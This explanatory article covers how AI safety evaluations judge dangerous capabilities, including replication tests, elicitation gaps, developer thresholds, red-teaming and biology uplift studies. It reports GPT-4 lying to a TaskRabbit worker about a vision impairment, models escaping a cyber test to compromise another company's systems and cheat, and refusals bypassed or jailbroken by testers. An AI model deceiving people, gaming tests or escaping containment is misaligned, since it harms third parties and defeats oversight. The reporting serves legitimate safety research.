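# How AI safety evaluations judge whether a limited system could become dangerous

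## What it means for a limited AI system to become dangerous

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers, government institutes and independent groups run to judge whether an AI system could cause severe harm. Many look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that would bring a particular person or group, or the AI system itself, materially closer to causing such harm. Skill at breaking into computer networks is one example. But a test examines a system at one moment and in one form. People can later give the same system better tools, retrain it, remove its safeguards or replace it with a stronger one, so evaluators also try to estimate what a system that is harmless now might do later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society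 exposed.

### The 2023 test of GPT-4

In an early test of this kind, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, that is, gather resources and set up copies of itself without human help. OpenAI gave ARC access to the model before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, reports that ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand subtasks to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself more robust.

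The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In one case, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

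ARC found the earlier versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at autonomous replication, and OpenAI published the limits of that finding alongside it. ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It also had not tested the final version released to the public, which could take in more text at once and solved problems better. Weakness in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

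Later that year, METR published a fuller set of tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It tested four systems, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks. All four found a password in a file system, but on eight of the twelve tasks, every system failed. In the phishing task, one system researched the wrong person, who shared a name with the target. It then built an unconvincing fake Harvard login page and got stuck clicking the wrong element while signing up for web hosting.

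### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model on its own only produces text. It is a very large mathematical function, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine which text it returns for a given input. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word across a large body of internet text, which gives it many of its general abilities. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. This makes the model more useful and easier to control. Developers also teach it to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

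To act in the world, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work over many steps. METR's scaffolds ran in a loop. The scaffold sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model wrote out its reasoning and then its chosen action, such as a command to run on a computer. The scaffold carried out the command, added the result to the model's input and prompted it for the next action. A model and its scaffold together make an agent. The same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds, so a test result measures the agent and is only a rough guide to the model's own abilities.

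Capability, what a system can do, also differs from propensity, what it tends to do. The developers of GPT-4 and Claude had trained them to refuse unethical requests, and the agents often did. These refusals would have hidden the capability METR was measuring, so a tester replaced each one with a sentence in which the model agreed to plan the task, then let the model continue. This was usually enough to get past the refusal. The phishing run described above needed ten such replacements, covering about 6% of the agent's actions.

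The distinction matters because an obedient system can cause harm by helping a malicious user, as *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out. The two problems can also occur together, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised another company's systems to cheat on the test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic capabilities and propensities from the permissions, available actions and setting that people give it. All of these can change after a test.

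### How a system can change after a reassuring test

The easiest way to change what a limited system can do is to write a better prompt or scaffold, or let the model try more often, without changing its weights. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite GPT-4 Turbo, whose success rate at exploiting memory flaws in a security benchmark rose from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold.

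Retraining changes the weights themselves, and it may make a model more dangerous even when done for another purpose. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 before release to make it more helpful and less harmful. When METR compared an early version with the released one, the released version completed a few more of the replication tasks.

A model can also lose its safeguards. This is a particular concern with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and alter them. Users can retrain such a model to stop refusing requests, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that this is quick and cheap.

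New tools and wider permissions can let a system act on what it knows. During OpenAI's testing, an outside expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a web search, a catalogue of chemicals for sale and a program for planning chemical synthesis. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found alternative compounds that a person could buy. OpenAI noted that the same procedure could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The expert then ordered one of the proposed chemicals, and it arrived at the expert's home even though the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address.

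A test usually follows a single copy of a system for a limited time, so scale is easy to overlook. Kinniment and colleagues consider what thousands or millions of copies might accomplish over years. At that scale, crude methods such as blackmail or ransomware could do significant harm even if no copy were more skilled than the one tested.

A limited system may also have a dangerous successor. METR warned in 2023 that its tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, meaning models with roughly a hundredfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Later replication results supported the warning. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 self-replication tasks that the UK AI Security Institute uses, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than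 at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The evidence for that period remains thin. Uuk and colleagues, who covered models up to mid-2025, found only two studies of autonomous replication, and their results conflicted. In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, reported that the model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could replicate from end to end in simplified tests. Real conditions are harder than any of these tests, but evaluators can no longer rely on the 2023 finding about GPT-4 to judge a current model.

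### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When an agent completes a task, it shows that it can do that task, at least in that setting, but a failure shows only that this attempt failed. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, a success gives a lower bound on what the system can do. A safety decision needs an upper bound, a level of ability that the system will not exceed whoever is using it.

A model's score on an evaluation depends on the method used, which includes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training. Evaluators try a set of methods and report the highest score they get. The danger depends on the highest score the model could reach with any method that users, thieves or the model itself might apply later. If evaluators try only some of those methods, the score they report cannot be higher than this maximum and may be much lower. The difference between the two is the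 elicitation gap, where elicitation means the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Trying more methods can narrow the gap, but evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone how much of it is left.

Repeating a test only reduces the uncertainty due to luck. If an agent fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate under that method could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, because an agent with that rate would fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty. A hundred straight failures lower the figure to about 3%. Both figures apply only to the scaffold tested. In 2023, METR ran each agent once on each task, for 48 runs in all, and many of the failures looked fragile. For one agent, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop, which METR thought small changes to the scaffold or the fine-tuning might affect.

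Researchers disagree about how far evaluators can get around the problem. Barnett and Thiergart hold that current methods cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has drawn out everything a model can do. They allow a partial exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only have to outperform the attackers. A developer can give evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as the right to fine-tune the model or access to a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. In the notation above, T can then cover everything in A. Evaluators lose this advantage if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. The advantage also provides little assurance about a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester discovered.

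The research group Redwood Research is more hopeful. Its paper *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound, a number that particular models will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. On this view, whether elicitation is good enough to establish that bound is a "messy empirical question". The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Redwood's bound holds only for a stated setting and under assumptions that the developer has to defend one by one.

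### The four steps of a capability evaluation

Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps: specify a risk metric, construct a proxy task, elicit the capability, and extrapolate from the proxy back to the risk. METR's replication tests are older than this scheme but fit it well.

The risk metric is the outcome the evaluator is worried about. It can be a quantity, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month, or a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a system can replicate itself. For replication, METR asked whether a system could, on its own, make money, use it to obtain computing power, install itself on new machines and switch to another approach when one failed. METR did not require the system to steal its own weights from the developer, because somebody else might already have leaked them.

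Evaluators cannot responsibly release a system to find out whether it is dangerous, so they need a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it. In one METR task, the agent had to install GPT-J, an open-source language model, on an Amazon cloud server and confirm that it produced text. METR gave an account to the agent, which still had to set up the server, install the software and write some simple code. METR deliberately chose tasks easier than real self-replication, so an agent that could replicate in the wild should manage most or all of them. An agent that cannot install another model using a supplied account will probably fail to install itself on a machine that it has to find and pay for. Proxy tasks are less realistic than the dangerous activity itself, and Uuk and colleagues suggest that a highly realistic test of the most dangerous properties may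 be impossible under responsible research practices.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the system to show what it can do. METR's best attempt at the GPT-J task set up a large server and copied relevant code onto it, which counted as partial completion. Another agent did not consider using a smaller server, and another failed to save the file containing its access key. A better prompt might prevent mistakes like these, so the result depends on whether the testers tried as hard as the people they stand in for. Redwood treats this as a substitution in which a red team (people who play the attacker) replaces the feared user and must be at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, would probably outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and be more capable. Similarly, the developer builds a deliberately pessimistic stand-in for the model, in case something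 in real use unlocks behaviour that never appeared in the test.

Evaluators then extrapolate from the test results to the risk metric. No agent finished the GPT-J task or most of the other tasks, and METR concluded that all four agents were far from autonomous replication. It also concluded that casual users of those versions of GPT-4 or Claude were highly unlikely to come close to it without access to fine-tuning. These limits match METR's own testing, which involved moderate effort, publicly known techniques and no fine-tuning. METR declined to extend the conclusion to future agents with better scaffolds, fine-tuned weights or larger models.

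Even a careful bound on a model's abilities assumes that the deployment stays the same. Scaffolds and post-training methods may improve radically, and Redwood Research concedes that a developer's red team probably cannot match the entire machine learning research community. It proposes forecasting these improvements and rerunning the evaluation as methods advance. Rerunning the evaluation protects people as long as the weights are secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can notice a dangerous rise in ability and restrict access. A later test of an open-weight model may still reveal the danger, but the developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

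## Deciding what level of ability counts as dangerous

Before evaluators can choose a useful test, someone has to decide which ability would be dangerous, in whose hands, and at what level. Developers record these decisions as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are needed. A threshold depends on a threat model, a specific account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. The threat model behind METR's replication tests was fairly simple, but threat models for human misuse take more work because attackers differ so much in what they can already do.

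### From a feared harm to a threshold

The CSIS guide, by Carter Musheno, explains threat modelling with an analogy of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm, such as the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard the harm is to cause, not how bad it would be. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder made of expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff and anything else that helps. Most actors already have some rungs, and AI can add others.

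To apply the analogy, an evaluator names the harm and the actor, lists what the actor already has, identifies the bottleneck that AI would remove, and records the barriers that would remain. For example, an actor may learn from a model how to enrich uranium but would still need centrifuges and fissile material. Musheno also recommends measuring how far the model changes the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of an attack, and whether the same ability helps defenders. After OpenAI's models compromised its systems in July 2026, the company Hugging Face reported using AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion in hours instead of days.

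The same AI ability can help one actor a great deal and another hardly at all. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used AI models of genomes to design thousands of candidate bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 were viable. The work took expert researchers, fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A malicious novice has almost none of these and could not make a biological weapon with the models alone, but a well-equipped laboratory already has most of them and could gain more from the models.

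Suppose an attack has five stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 2% chance of completing the fifth, which is the bottleneck. If the stages are independent and the novice gets one attempt, the chance of completing all five is about 0.1%. A model that raises the novice's chance to 90% on each of the four easier stages brings the overall chance to 1.3%. A model that helps only with the bottleneck, raising the chance there to 50%, brings the overall chance to 3.1%. A model could therefore do well on most of an evaluation and still add less danger than one that helps with a single stage.

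Developers set thresholds for only some of the harms they can imagine. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must meet five criteria to get one. It must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that the same actor could not achieve the same outcome at the same scale and cost without advanced AI. Its harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

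Autonomous replication, the ability that ARC looked for in GPT-4, does not meet OpenAI's criteria. The company still studies it but considers the threat models too immature to set a threshold. Anthropic started with a replication threshold in 2023. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company downgraded this in October 2024 to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, because the levels of ability it had first considered did not seem to need stricter safeguards. Neither company's policy now has a separate threshold for replication.

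### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could do without it. Its size depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, but Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons.

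If the baseline is updated as the technology improves, evaluations could miss a large increase in risk. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success at a harmful task with 2021 tools, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. No model seems much more dangerous than the one before it, but with the fifth the novice has an 11% chance. Comparing every model with the 2021 tools shows the whole increase.

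Companies also use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models, which can lead to very different decisions. If two companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, an attacker who loses access to one can switch to the other. Each company could then truthfully call its own marginal risk low, even if the total risk were high.

All three developers allow for this argument. Google may treat the weaker safeguards on a similar public model as evidence that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer. If the argument plays a major part in an Anthropic decision, the company's board and its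 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk assessment. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

OpenAI divides its thresholds into High and Critical. A High capability would significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one would open a new route "with no ready precedent". Google's Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that, without safeguards, could lead to severe harm. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for lesser but still significant harm. Anthropic's current thresholds have no such tiers.

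| Danger | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Can "significantly help" people "with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, them | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating them | Critical: gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Tracked: creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
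| New biological or chemical weapons | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a new or regulated biological agent without human intervention | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human intervention | Critical: gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
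| Automated AI research | Can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | High: equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical: substantially accelerates AI progress, or can replace any team working on AI capabilities at similar cost |

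OpenAI's thresholds are likely to change. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were by then approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised version yet.

Google's wording is harder for an evaluator to apply than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because it refers to expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. The evaluator has to estimate how many people would try and how well defences would hold. Since both can change, the same model could cross the level in one year and not in another. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe what a person could do with the model, which is closer to something an experiment can measure.

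Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for cyberattacks and, since February 2026, none for radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research group GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that the company may consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although it gave no reason for omitting them.

The companies also differ in how they treat systems that might act against their operators. Anthropic has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. Google tracks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might seriously undermine human control. OpenAI treats such abilities as research topics, but it requires a separate report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches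 High or Critical in one of its other categories.

The threshold for automated AI research is hard to define because it concerns a rate of change. Anthropic measures progress in multiples. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version does not count cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors cancel out the speedup.

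Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards and security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those measures would be. The question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Before Google externally deploys a model that has reached a Critical level, it needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

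### Making one threshold measurable

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". To test for this, an evaluator has to define each phrase in terms of something observable.

The evaluator must first decide what kind of people the model might be helping. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, whereas OpenAI asks for a basic *relevant* background. One evaluator might recruit physics and computing graduates, and another only people who have worked in a biology laboratory. A model might help the biologists less, because they already know some of what it could tell them, or more, because they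 can act on its advice. The evaluator must also decide how large a group may be and how much time and money it has. Anthropic mentions "relatively small teams" in its safety recommendations but gives no number.

"Help" could mean help with one difficult stage of creating a biological threat or with the whole process. OpenAI tests models on five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which CSIS also cites, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure, though this does not prove that the effect is zero. An evaluator who counts help with planning might conclude that such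 models had crossed the threshold, while one who requires success in the laboratory would conclude that nobody had shown this.

Even if the two agreed on the task, they could disagree about "significantly". Multiplying the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 4.7 would raise a success rate of 10% without AI to about 34%, and a rate of 1% to about 4.5%. An evaluator who looks at odds ratios would see the same effect in both cases, while one who requires an increase of at least ten percentage points would count only the first as significant. Neither rule is obviously right, since a rise of 3.5 points could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying and each success could kill many people.

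The scale of harm also needs a definition. OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths or grave injuries gives evaluators at least a rough number to apply. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For new weapons, it specifies consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A pathogen likely to kill 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition, but evaluators could disagree about whether it meets Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

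A measurable version of the threshold might use teams of up to three biology graduates with six months and a fixed budget. A model would cross it if the teams completed a harmless procedure, similar in difficulty to the dangerous one, at least ten percentage points more often with the model than with the tools available in 2021. Another evaluator could reasonably choose two years, a different degree or a five-point increase and reach the opposite conclusion about the same model. Experiments that measure how much a model helps cannot settle how much help society should tolerate.

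Finally, someone has to decide how to classify a model when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations, treats some models as having crossed a threshold because OpenAI could not rule out that they had. Its examples of each level of biological help show how fine the distinctions can be. The lowest tier includes troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The next tier, which matches the High threshold, involves accurate, successful troubleshooting and advice similar to talking with an expert.

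### Why Anthropic moved from safety levels to arguments

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 relied on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which mainly addresses the threat of chemical and biological weapons from people with fairly modest resources and expertise.

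In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and instead required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Two weeks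 earlier, Anthropic (2026) had described a similar problem with its AI research threshold, writing in its log of policy updates that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic had also come to doubt that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its own top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of AI development. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

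Anthropic now specifies what a developer should be able to argue and gives it more freedom to choose the evidence, so developers can adopt better tests as they appear. For known weapons, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects this to require evidence that users cannot reliably get around the model's restrictions, along with precautions against opportunistic theft. The disagreements described above remain, because the standard now depends on what counts as "significantly" more likely. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge their arguments.

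OpenAI has begun to move in the same direction. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI regards full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term aim.

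### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic recommends the strong argument to the whole industry, but does not promise to follow that recommendation regardless of what competitors do. For biological and chemical weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

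Critics objected most strongly to the loss of the commitment to pause. Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report that calls the risk too high but defends a release would not have the same effect.

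Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. On the day of its release, he replied to the expected criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post he wrote in a personal capacity. He argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that readers could easily have taken the policy as binding.

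The earlier texts partly support this defence. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The commitment to pause was therefore always conditional, but the exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the common impression that the commitment was firm.

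The rewrite also changed Anthropic's starting point from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors fell short, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make the strong argument. It will do the same to match its competitors if all those with such models can make that argument. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other situations.

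Anthropic also argues that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means a very expensive upgrade or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund broadly accept this reasoning and came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. They prefer openness about constraints to promises the company would not keep, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic will be assessing its own work. Its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or when the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

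## Choosing tests that stand in for the real danger

Evaluators need proxy tasks to judge whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold because, as CSIS points out, a safe test cannot fully reproduce a classified network, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis. Much of the evaluators' skill is in knowing what conclusions each proxy can support.

A proxy can help show that a model probably has a dangerous ability or that it probably lacks it. Which of these it can show depends mostly on how hard the proxy is compared with causing the real harm. METR's replication tasks were easier than real replication, so failure was reassuring, but success would have proved little. When a proxy is at least as hard as causing the real harm, success is alarming, but failure proves little. Many proxies are easier in some ways and harder in others, and these may support neither conclusion.

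Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the first broad sets of such tests in March 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (close to what METR called autonomous replication) and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Evaluators still use these kinds of tests, but models have improved so much that many of the early tasks would now be too easy.

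### Question sets and written tasks

A list of questions is the cheapest test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has private sets for biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Other AI models mark the answers. Most of the cost is in writing good questions, paying experts to answer them for comparison and checking that the automatic marking is reliable. Testing another model after that takes little work.

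People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions. By 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs, which works out to roughly 61%. On biology questions about troubleshooting failed experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models almost twice that.

These scores measure what a model knows and can explain. Low scores were useful for ruling out danger, because a model that cannot explain why a cell culture died is unlikely to rescue a novice's experiment. Models now outscore the experts, so question sets alone can no longer rule out danger. High scores don't establish danger either, because a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

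Longer written tasks test something a little closer to the real danger. AISI asks models to write complete protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and scores them out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI also had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. This is slow and expensive, but it shows whether protocols that score well also work in practice. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. This shows that a model can supply a workable plan, but not that a novice could follow it.

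### Agent tasks and expert red-teaming

An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, and the evaluator checks what it achieves. The usual form in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", where the agent must exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a hidden piece of text. Since a program can check whether the agent found the right text, evaluators can easily run many attempts. Comparing the agent with people takes more work. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and relied on estimates for the rest.

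Evaluators also use agent tasks in biology. In one from AISI, the model has to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. By late 2025, models could find the right sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to join the sequences in the correct order. Success shows that a model has the particular skill the task requires. Failure on easy tasks is some evidence of safety, provided the evaluators tried hard to help the model succeed.

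In expert red-teaming, a specialist looks for problems without following a fixed set of tasks, as the outside expert who used GPT-4 to find and order a chemical did. Specialists also test safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak that was already public to one model. For another model, released within six months of the first, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak.

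Red-teaming relies mainly on skilled people's time, and its results depend on who those people are, so it is hard to repeat exactly. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that these experts did not find one in the time they had. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Even a successful jailbreak does not prove that the model is dangerous, because the answers it unlocks may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

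### Two biology studies with different results

Most thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model would help a person. An uplift study measures this directly by comparing how people perform a task with and without AI. Two such studies, discussed earlier in the dispute over what counts as "significant" help, gave very different results. One is AISI's study of protocol writing, and the other is the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

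| | UK AI Security Institute | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Non-experts | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
| Comparison | Frontier models against the internet alone | Frontier models plus the internet against the internet alone |
| Outcome | Writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus | Completing three laboratory tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production |
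| Result | 4.7 times the odds of success with AI | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
| Confidence interval | 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate |

AISI's interval lies well above 1, so the models almost certainly helped people write better protocols, which is uplift at the planning stage. The study did not require anyone to grow cells, obtain materials or produce a virus.

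Hong and colleagues tested the practical work by randomly assigning 77 people to use AI models and 76 to use only the internet. Between June and August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory near Boston. Together, the tasks imitated reverse genetics, which means building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

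Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished all three core tasks. Because so few succeeded, the interval includes both a large drop in the success rate and a rise of more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

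Still, the trial is good evidence against a laboratory effect as large as the one AISI found for writing protocols, at least for those participants and models. AISI found that AI multiplied the odds of success by 4.7. The same effect in the trial would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 25%, but the upper end of the interval corresponds to only about 17%. Active Site, which ran the trial, similarly concludes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that there was probably no large effect but there were signs of modest help.

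Those signs came mostly from partial progress. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

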